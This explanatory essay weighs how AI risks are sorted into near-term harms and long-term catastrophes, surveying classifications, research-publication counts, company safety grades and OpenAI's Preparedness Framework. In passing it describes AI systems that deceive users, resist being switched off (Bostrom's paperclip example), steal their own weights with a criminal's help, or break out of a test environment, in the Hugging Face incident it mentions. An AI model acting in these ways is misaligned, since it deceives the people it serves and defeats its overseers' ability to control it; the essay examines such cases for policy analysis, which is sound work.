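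On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI despite warning against it, and write that it "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports more specific charges from the centre, including that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

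This combines the two groups' complaints. The charge about branding resembles what Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023, and the charge about weakened pledges resembles Leike's. The signatories are just as mixed. They include Price; Émile Torres, an activist against the philosophies that inspired much of the concern about superintelligence; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

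That breadth makes the signatures weak evidence about priorities, since the signatories would divide a safety budget in very different ways. The text doesn't mention bias or fraud, or how a company should organise its safety teams.

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the sale, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its warnings about AI evidently didn't deter investors, but the sum doesn't show that they attracted any. Less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining its next model. A simple version of the commercial argument would not lead one to expect this, although a short delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a model.

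### The facts in dispute

The critics who see future risks as a distraction depend on these claims:

- Attention to future risks reduces the attention, research or legislation that current harms receive. If both rise together, the argument loses much of its force.
- Companies gain more from warning about their own technology, through investment and weaker rules, than they lose through public alarm.
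- The chance of losing control of AI is small enough to set aside, or at least too small to justify what people now spend on it.

The critics who blame commercial incentives depend on different ones:

- Work on future risks gets less computing power and fewer staff than companies promise, and loses out to products more often than other safety work does.
- Researchers who move to other teams do less of this work, or have less influence over releases.
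- Experience with today's models is not enough to prepare for much more capable ones, so that somebody has to work on problems that have not yet appeared.

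## The argument against sorting risks by time

Both groups of critics assume that current harms and future risks are separate subjects, and argue about which one companies neglect. Some academics object to the division itself because they think that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions that have little to do with dates, and that today's harms can lead to later catastrophes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a government-backed group of experts now publish classifications that sort risks mainly by cause. These classifications have their own problems, and a company can't use them to decide what to work on first.

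### Four dimensions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers used the two terms and found that they ran four dimensions together:

- Capability: whether the concern is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impact: whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate.
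- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the very large ones.

Each dimension is a scale with many intermediate positions. Capability and impact both concern time in some sense, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives. One person may work on superintelligence because the harm could be enormous, without expecting it soon, while another works on biased hiring software because there is good evidence of harm.

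Even careful writers mix time with capability when they define these categories. Miles Brundage, who later led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote in 2017 that near-term issues were those society is "grappling with today". He defined long-term issues as those that arise only with much more advanced AI or become much worse with it. A problem that exists now and will get much worse as AI advances is therefore both near-term and long-term.

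AI surveillance is a problem of that kind, and a useful comparison with loss of control, which people usually call long-term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving at relevant ones such as working autonomously. The Hugging Face incident came seven months later, but breaking out of a test environment is still far from escaping control for good. The placements in the table are rough judgements.

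| Dimension | AI surveillance | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Current systems are enough | Probably needs more capable systems |
| Impact | Immediate, but could last for generations if it keeps a dictatorship in power | Date unknown; permanent if nobody can regain control |
| Certainty | Good evidence of its spread; long-term political effects are speculative | Mostly theory and laboratory tests |
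| Extremity | From one person under watch to a whole population | Up to human extinction |

Surveillance and loss of control don't fit their usual labels well. Surveillance counts as near-term because the technology exists, but its worst effects may be distant and very large. Loss of control counts as long-term, but Bristow and colleagues point out that the problem of controlling AI may cause significant harm within a decade. A company that assigns surveillance to its team for current harms may handle privacy complaints but never consider how constant monitoring affects a democracy over 20 years.

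Prunkl and Whittlestone were especially worried about this sort of gap. They thought researchers had neglected questions about the lasting effects of existing technology, such as whether unfair algorithms could make inequality irreversible. They also wanted more work on the middle of each scale, such as what particular industries might look like in five to ten years.

The labels also cause misunderstandings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect such AI soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on a date. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether working on the problem today is important and likely to succeed.

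Their modest remedy is to ask researchers to specify which dimension they mean, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and find out what people with other priorities believe. This is good advice for a discussion, but a company can't organise its staff by all four dimensions, because even splitting each one in two would give 16 categories.

### How present AI could make later catastrophes more likely

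A stronger objection to sorting by time is that the categories are causally connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) bases its argument on two definitions from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, permanent collapse or unending dystopia. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

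They argue that AI was already a risk factor in 2022, without any artificial general intelligence, and trace several pathways:

- Rivalry between states: a race to build better AI takes money and attention from other dangers and tempts developers to skip safety work, so a misaligned AGI becomes more likely. It also raises tensions that could end in war. AI-assisted hacking adds to those tensions.
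- Misuse: someone uses AI to design a pathogen or to spread disinformation.
- Surveillance: AI helps a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. A 2019 study had found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, including in advanced democracies.
- Information: the software that chooses what people see on social media spreads falsehoods and deepens political divisions. People who distrust the authorities are then less likely to follow health advice in a pandemic, and voters find it harder to agree on climate policy.
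- Corporate power: technology companies lobby governments, which become worse at dealing with serious threats.
- Emissions: training large models adds to climate change.

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram, rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while surveillance affects only one. They tentatively conclude that rivalry deserves more research. But the number of connections doesn't show how strong they are, and one strong pathway could matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call such conclusions highly uncertain and suggest adding numerical estimates. They make a good case that the pathways exist, but don't establish how much of the total risk they account for.

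The pathways also differ in who could block them. A safety team at an AI company can stop its model from helping with a pathogen and look for customers running disinformation campaigns. It can't end the rivalry between the United States and China, although the company's haste may contribute to the race. The causal argument is therefore better suited to governments and research funders than to a company deciding whether to merge two teams.

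### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, present harms mostly make some other disaster more likely. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), arguing that these harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe.

In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The best-known example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The superintelligence kills people so that they can't switch it off, and turns everything it can reach into paper clips.

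In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken markets, governments and public trust. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, because each emission seems minor and the damage comes from the total.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts set off market crashes and riots, and people who have learned to distrust everything they read can't agree on what to do. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional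 conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario makes the mechanism clear, but its trigger is too large to test the idea well. An attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for any society, however healthy, so a lot of the damage comes from that single event.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, a health crisis in one region that disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since the world economy recovered.

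The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for early signs of instability. Computer simulations could then test the accumulative hypothesis, which for now is plausible but largely untested.

Other philosophers have begun to use the distinction. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh applies it to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model of existential risk, and argues that the model has to become more complicated to cover more of the ways a threat could arise.

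The two kinds of catastrophe call for different precautions. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, similar to the international system that limits nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, the proposal is a network of bodies that each monitor one part of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks building up across many banks.

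AI companies' rules are mostly suited to decisive catastrophes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers catastrophic harm, and the company applies it to its own models one at a time. If ten companies each release products that slightly weaken public trust, perhaps none will ever reach a threshold. A team for current harms would probably see some of the damage but would treat each case as small. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem", meaning that separate ways of classifying risk leave gaps where dangers build up unnoticed.

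### Agreement on policy without agreement on theory

People can cooperate without settling any of this. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which two sides agree on what to do while leaving aside their disagreement about why. This makes sense if the dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

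They suggest four subjects on which people worried about near-term and long-term problems could work together:

- Norms for publishing AI research that others might misuse.
- International rules for military AI.
- Protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation.
- Limits on systems that let authorities steer what citizens think and do.

On the last of these, for example, both sides could vote for the same law for different reasons. One side supports the limits because such systems already threaten privacy and freedom. The other fears "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values on all later ones.

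Stix and Maas also look at how earlier scientific communities influenced policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defence agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with policymakers and Soviet colleagues, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed an opportunity to promote responsible development. A few selected cases can't prove that unity brings influence, but ministers have reason to listen less to experts who contradict each other.

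They acknowledge the drawbacks. An agreement may break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It is a temporary measure, and adopting it too early could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also produce only a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, when people need something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

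The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026 has some of these features. Its signatories hold very different views of AI, but they agreed on a criticism of one company, which is easier than agreeing on a rule. Bristow and colleagues are more hopeful, noting that the two camps already support many of the same policy proposals. But agreeing on policies doesn't settle how many people a company should assign to each problem.

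### Classifications by cause

OpenAI's 2025 classification divides risks into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Societal disruption covers the side effects of rapid change, such as growing inequality, social tension, or authoritarian states getting ahead of democratic ones. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at one distinct moment, but now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This makes sorting risks by time less natural, because there's no obvious moment for one team to hand over to the next.

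Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's classification, which has four areas:

- Misuse: a user tells the AI to do harm that its developer didn't intend, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, for example by giving convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
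- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it. An AI that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person or system would not have prevented it.

The paper separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks because each needs a different kind of defence. A developer can limit misuse by restricting access and watching for suspicious requests. It can address misalignment by supervising training better and by guarding against the model as it would against an employee who might be a spy. Ordinary testing prevents many mistakes, while structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create alone. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

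Shah and colleagues don't claim that the four areas never overlap or that they cover every risk. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and in that case Shah and colleagues would use defences against both misuse and misalignment. Google DeepMind's teams, at least in 2024, followed time horizons more closely than these areas, so a company can organise its staff differently from the way it classifies defences.

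Bengio and colleagues wrote their review for governments, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

Before sorting the risks, however, the 2026 edition narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", defined as those at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these to others, including a United Nations panel, partly because evidence is thinnest at the frontier. It therefore selected risks by capability and then sorted them by cause. Prunkl was one of the two lead writers, and Bucknall, Kasirzadeh and Stix also contributed, but they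 may not all have favoured the narrower scope.

The largest collection of risks, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By March 2026 it contained 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. It sorts them by area of harm and by three causal variables: whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and when it occurs.

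In the repository, "when" means whether the harm occurs before or after the AI is deployed. A privacy leak last week and an attack by a superintelligence in 2040 would both count as "post-deployment", so this timing variable can't separate current harms from future risks.

Risks are also hard to classify by whether people or AI cause them. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded in the category "other" because the source was unclear or the harm came from people and AI acting together.

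### One risk in four classifications

All four classifications treat a criminal's cyberattack as misuse or something very close to it. Surveillance is harder to classify, for example when a government buys face-recognition software built for surveillance and uses it to track its critics.

| Classification | Criminal's cyberattack | Government tracking its critics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Human misuse | Human misuse |
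| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Unclear; perhaps a structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | No section of its own |
| Slattery and colleagues | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors and misuse, but in a different subcategory |

The answers differ because the definitions differ. OpenAI counts any use that violates "laws and democratic values" as misuse, whatever the software was made for. Google DeepMind counts a use as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. This case doesn't qualify, because the developer intended the software for such customers. It isn't misalignment or a mistake either, because the software works as planned. Under the repository's categories, a human causes the harm intentionally and after deployment, but the same is true of the cyberattack.

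Sorting by cause therefore doesn't remove disputes about where a risk belongs. It may also create a difficulty that sorting by time doesn't have, because someone has to establish the cause first. A company that finds an AI agent inside its network may not know for days whether a person sent it, but it needs somebody in charge from the first hour.

The causes also affect each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is safer in one way but more useful to someone planning an attack. The paper argues that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and recommends adding other protections, especially good governance. A misalignment team that never spoke to the misuse team could increase the overall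 danger.

### What a company should do first

The best argument for sorting by time is that a company can't work on every risk at once. "Misuse" includes both a phishing email that a customer sent this morning and a biological weapon that nobody has built. A manager with ten researchers has to choose between them, and knowing that both are misuse doesn't help the manager decide.

The people who sort by cause also need to set priorities, and those priorities still depend partly on time, along with capability and certainty. OpenAI writes that it deals with each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". Shah and colleagues prioritize risks if they can foresee how the necessary capabilities would arise. They plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave new dangers from superintelligence for later.

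Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, whose work connects present and future dangers, still use the terms "near-term", "mid-term" and "long-term" to describe AI itself. They think the terms are useful if people define them precisely, but their own definitions, which come from the researcher Seth Baum, are based mainly on capability. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence.

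Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that expected dates affect priorities, since preparing for advanced AI is more urgent for someone who expects fast progress. But a planner also needs to know how long the preparation will take. Suppose a company expects a new kind of fraud in one year and can build a filter against it in a month. It also expects a much more dangerous problem in five years, and the research to prevent it will take five years. The company can wait 11 months before starting on the filter, but it must start the research today. A manager who worked through the risks in order of arrival would start the research too late.

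Dates are also uncertain. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030, but they are very unsure. They therefore prefer defences that developers can quickly add to existing training methods, and accept that these may be imperfect. This is sensible if powerful AI might arrive soon, but it gives lower priority to slower research with stronger guarantees, which a company may need if powerful AI arrives later.

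A company could combine the two approaches by putting someone in charge of each cause of risk and giving them a schedule. The head of misuse, for example, would be responsible for preventing both fraud and biological weapons attacks, with separate deadlines for each.

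## Does attention to future risks reduce attention to present harms?

The distraction argument assumes that attention is scarce, so attention to future risks reduces attention to current harms. Whether this happens depends on whether one means public concern, researchers' effort, or AI companies' staff and computing power. Experiments have directly tested the effect on public concern, and counts of published papers give indirect evidence about research effort. Very little information about company budgets is public.

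### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

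Participants judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If stories about extinction distract people, the group that read them should rate immediate risks lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between these two groups in each study.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
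|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, on a 1–5 scale | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, on a 1–10 scale | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, on a 1–10 scale | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument implies, although most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they adjusted the results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 in the first study is clearly significant.

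The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly misses significance after the adjustment. In the third study, more people answered the same question, each rating every statement instead of one chosen at random, and there was no drop. The earlier drop therefore looks like a fluke, but it is the only evidence in these experiments that attention to future risks reduces attention to present harms.

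People who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants overall still considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that people can talk about distant dangers without becoming less alert to current ones.

This is good evidence about how people react to a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate two dangers as serious without choosing between them, while newspaper editors have to choose which articles to run. If an article about extinction replaces one about biased hiring software, readers never see the second, and an experiment that compares extinction headlines with no headlines can't detect that loss.

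### Legislators

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which individuals stop caring about present harms. It leaves open whether attention to future risks shifts political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from those harms.

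Legislative priorities can change even if public opinion doesn't. A legislator may worry equally about fraud and extinction but have time this year for only one bill. But voters who care mostly about present harms may push legislators to deal with those first, whatever executives say about superintelligence.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee behind the warning listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The warning does not show that anyone had neglected present harms.

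Counting laws would be a start, but the count would be hard to interpret. For example, a critic could call California's SB 53, which deals with frontier AI, a distraction from discrimination or fraud. To show that, the critic would need to know what the legislature would have passed instead, and it might not have passed anything.

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, which is a clearer case of attention moving away from present harms. Other bodies may have taken on the subjects it dropped, though.

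### What companies and universities publish

Published papers are the best public record of research effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It sorted them by subject, with the help of a language model, to see how much of the research studied AI before deployment and how much studied its effects once people were using it.

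Companies increasingly concentrated on the first kind, mainly testing models and training them to behave as intended. Strauss and colleagues write that ethics and bias now get attention only from academic researchers.

Keywords connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, appeared in 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). These counts give an institution with half of a paper's authors half the credit. Companies had only six papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. No corporate or university paper dealt with addiction to chatbots or with users who form relationships with them.

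The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research. The study reports a total of 9,439 generative AI papers, but its table lists only 8,261 (6,104 from universities and 2,157 from companies). The difference is exactly the number of safety papers, 1,178, so either the table's generative AI counts exclude them or the total counts them twice. The percentages don't depend on this total.

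Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. Their counts can't separate the two causes. If companies avoid studying addiction because the results could hurt sales or be used to sue them, they would probably avoid it even if nobody worked on superintelligence.

Universities have no product to protect, yet they devoted only 6% of their papers to these subjects, which also counts against the distraction argument. One likely reason is that companies hold the data on how people use their models, and outsiders see very little of it. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to this data.

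Research before deployment is also not necessarily research on future risks. A company that tests a chatbot for racial bias before release is working on a current harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improved today's chatbots, is also pre-deployment work. The keywords mix the categories too, since the list for behavioural risks includes "reward-hacking", which alignment researchers also work on.

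Finally, papers cover only the work a company chooses to publish. The study leaves out system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. Much of the work on current harms is monitoring accounts and blocking abuse, which rarely leads to a paper, so companies may do considerably more about current harms than these counts suggest.

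### Growth at research conferences

If safety research were crowding out work on present harms, one would expect that work to shrink as safety research grew. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) has the most recent data. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and uses language models to classify each by its title and abstract. It defines "ethics" as research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. It defines "safety" narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems.

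| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Accepted papers on safety outnumbered those on ethics in 2025, and Silva describes safety as overshadowing ethics, the older field. But the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of the total rose slightly. Together, the two fields grew from about 5% of accepted papers to more than 12%, so they gained share from other subjects in AI.

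The share of ethics papers did fall, to 4.2% in 2025, at the seven machine learning and language processing conferences that publish nearly all the safety papers. This is the study's best evidence of crowding out, but these conferences were growing very quickly, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer ethics papers.

Attention to future risks is also unlikely to have crowded out work on present harms. Nearly three quarters of the conference papers on safety are about interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, or alignment training, all of which can help with current products. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The true share is probably higher, because researchers often publish such work as preprints or blog posts, which Silva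 doesn't count.

Silva's main concern is racial harm, which has long been neglected but is not losing attention. Papers focused on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, in line with ethics research as a whole. But only eight of all the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva argues that this neglect matters more as safety research becomes the model for how everyone evaluates AI. A field can therefore ignore a harm without taking researchers away from it, and the remedy might be to broaden safety research rather than cut it.

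The classification of papers by purpose is uncertain. A second language model agreed only moderately with the first, after allowing for chance, on whether safety or ethics was a main purpose of a paper, though the two largely agreed on which papers to keep and which ones named Black communities. The study also leaves out journals and workshops. Counting papers can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster if safety research had stayed small. Finding that out would require tracking whether individual researchers and grants switched from one field to the other.

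### Two fields that rarely meet

Crowding out would be most likely if safety and ethics drew on the same people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords to label 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics or mixed, then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between authors in the same field, significantly more than chance would produce.

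In the same study, chains of co-authors linked the two fields somewhat less often than they would have if the field labels had been random. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but this is mostly because a few authors have a great many co-authors. The figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, which weakens their conclusion that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The 83.1% figure also overstates how divided the authors are, because 51% of those in the network count as mixed, with keywords from both fields in their papers.

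Two fields can both grow while ignoring each other, and safety and ethics research both grew over these years, so their separation does not mean that they compete. If few people move between the fields, it is less likely that safety has grown by taking researchers away from ethics. The fields could still compete for the same grants, which co-authorship does not measure.

Open hostility is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how each of 3,555 papers from the two fields dealt with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as not engaging substantially with the other field, only 32 papers as attempts to discredit it, and 59 as attempts to connect the two fields' problems.

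Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as partly a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but they measure neither. They also point out that the two fields share some problems, such as understanding how a model reaches its answers. Even without competition, researchers who don't read each other's work may duplicate it or miss problems that involve both fields.

### Company grades

There is less evidence on companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives nine companies separate grades for current harms and for existential safety, meaning their readiness to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, from A+ to F. If companies had to choose between the two areas, those with good grades in one should tend to have bad grades in the other.

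| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies with the best grades for current harms are also the only three that avoid an F for existential safety. Converting the letter grades to numbers gives a correlation of about 0.75 between the two. A perfect match would give 1, and a trade-off would give a negative number. The figure is rough because it covers only nine companies, six of which have the same F for existential safety, but it is well above zero.

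This is evidence against the idea that companies specialise in one category and abandon the other, but there may still be a trade-off within each company. Anthropic may do better than Mistral on both categories because it cares more about safety or has more money for it, and still have to decide whether its next ten researchers work on present harms or future risks.

The grades depend mostly on public information, so a company that publishes a lot may do well in every domain partly because the experts have something to assess. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute can't check their answers. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. An expert who generally trusts a company may grade it generously on everything, which would make the two columns look more alike than they should.

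The current-harms grade covers only part of current harm. It relies heavily on standard tests of models and on safeguards such as watermarks, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute says the grade probably understates the harm, since effects on education or on users' independence of thought are hard to measure. The existential-safety grades may be so harsh partly because the institute campaigns on extreme risks and several of its experts are known for their concern about them.

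Changes within one company would be a better test than differences between companies. If Meta, for example, improved on existential safety and got worse on current harms over several years, that would at least be consistent with a trade-off. The Index comes out twice a year, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that few grades rose above a C in the previous edition either. But the institute has since added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current-harms domain, and these alone could lower a company's grade.

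### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can't tell whether one category takes resources from another without knowing what companies spend on each, and the available figures are too patchy to show this. OpenAI's count of about 200 safety staff doesn't divide them by category. In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI mentioned a $2 million grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health, which is a current harm, and said the OpenAI Foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a main focus. But the $1 billion comes from the nonprofit, and the wider commitment behind it includes work on curing disease, so comparing the two amounts would reveal almost nothing about how the company sets priorities.

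Silva points out that most published safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that treats Black users worse doesn't trigger any response they require. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. But a company can also address unequal treatment in other policies, as Anthropic does in its usage policy.

A useful disclosure would include these figures for every year:

- The number of full-time staff working on current harms, emerging risks and future risks, and how many moved from one category to another.
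- The computing power each category used, with research counted separately from the filters that run all day on a live product.
- The work that serves more than one category, such as interpretability, listed on its own so that a company can't assign it to whichever category looks neglected.

Shares alone could mislead, because the share of safety staff working on current harms can fall while their number grows. In an invented example, a company has 100 safety staff, with 60 on current harms and 40 on future risks. A year later it has 150, with 70 on current harms and 80 on future risks. The share on current harms has fallen from 60% to 47%, but ten more people work on them. If the total had stayed at 100 and the split had changed to 45 and 55, 15 fewer people would be working on current harms, and the critics would have a much stronger case. Even in the first case, the critics would want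 to know whether the number of users had grown, because ten more people may not be enough for twice as many users.

The figures should also cover work on capabilities and products, since safety teams may be losing resources to that work rather than to each other. If a company cut work on both current harms and future risks to train a larger model, the two groups of critics would be blaming each other for a decision that hurt them both.

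OpenAI could test whether research on future risks takes resources from work on current harms by comparing its records from before and after it closed the Superalignment team. If the team had been taking people and chips from work on current harms, some of them should have gone to that work afterwards. If they went to building the next model instead, closing the team did not help the people harmed by current products.

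## Do risks stay in the category they were given?

Spending figures for each category would mean little if risks kept moving between categories. Some movement is unavoidable, although dividing safety work by horizon assumes that a company can assign a risk to a team and leave it there. If a forecast comes true, an emerging risk becomes a current harm, and the people who studied it have to pass their work to the people who look after products. The division can still work as long as somebody takes over. OpenAI's handling of persuasion, flattery in ChatGPT and the Hugging Face incident shows how this handover can go wrong.

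### Persuasion leaves the framework

In December 2023, persuasion was one of the four areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. The top of the scale was a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The Decoder quoted Altman as expecting AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...".

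Sixteen months later, OpenAI published the second version of the framework. Alongside the Tracked Categories, it has "Research Categories", for which OpenAI is still developing tests. The table shows what happened to the four original areas.

| Area in December 2023 | Place in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in research |
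| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication in research |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

Only cybersecurity kept its place intact, and only persuasion left altogether. OpenAI now tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a believable route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
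- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's threshold for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- Net new: people could not have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it from following.

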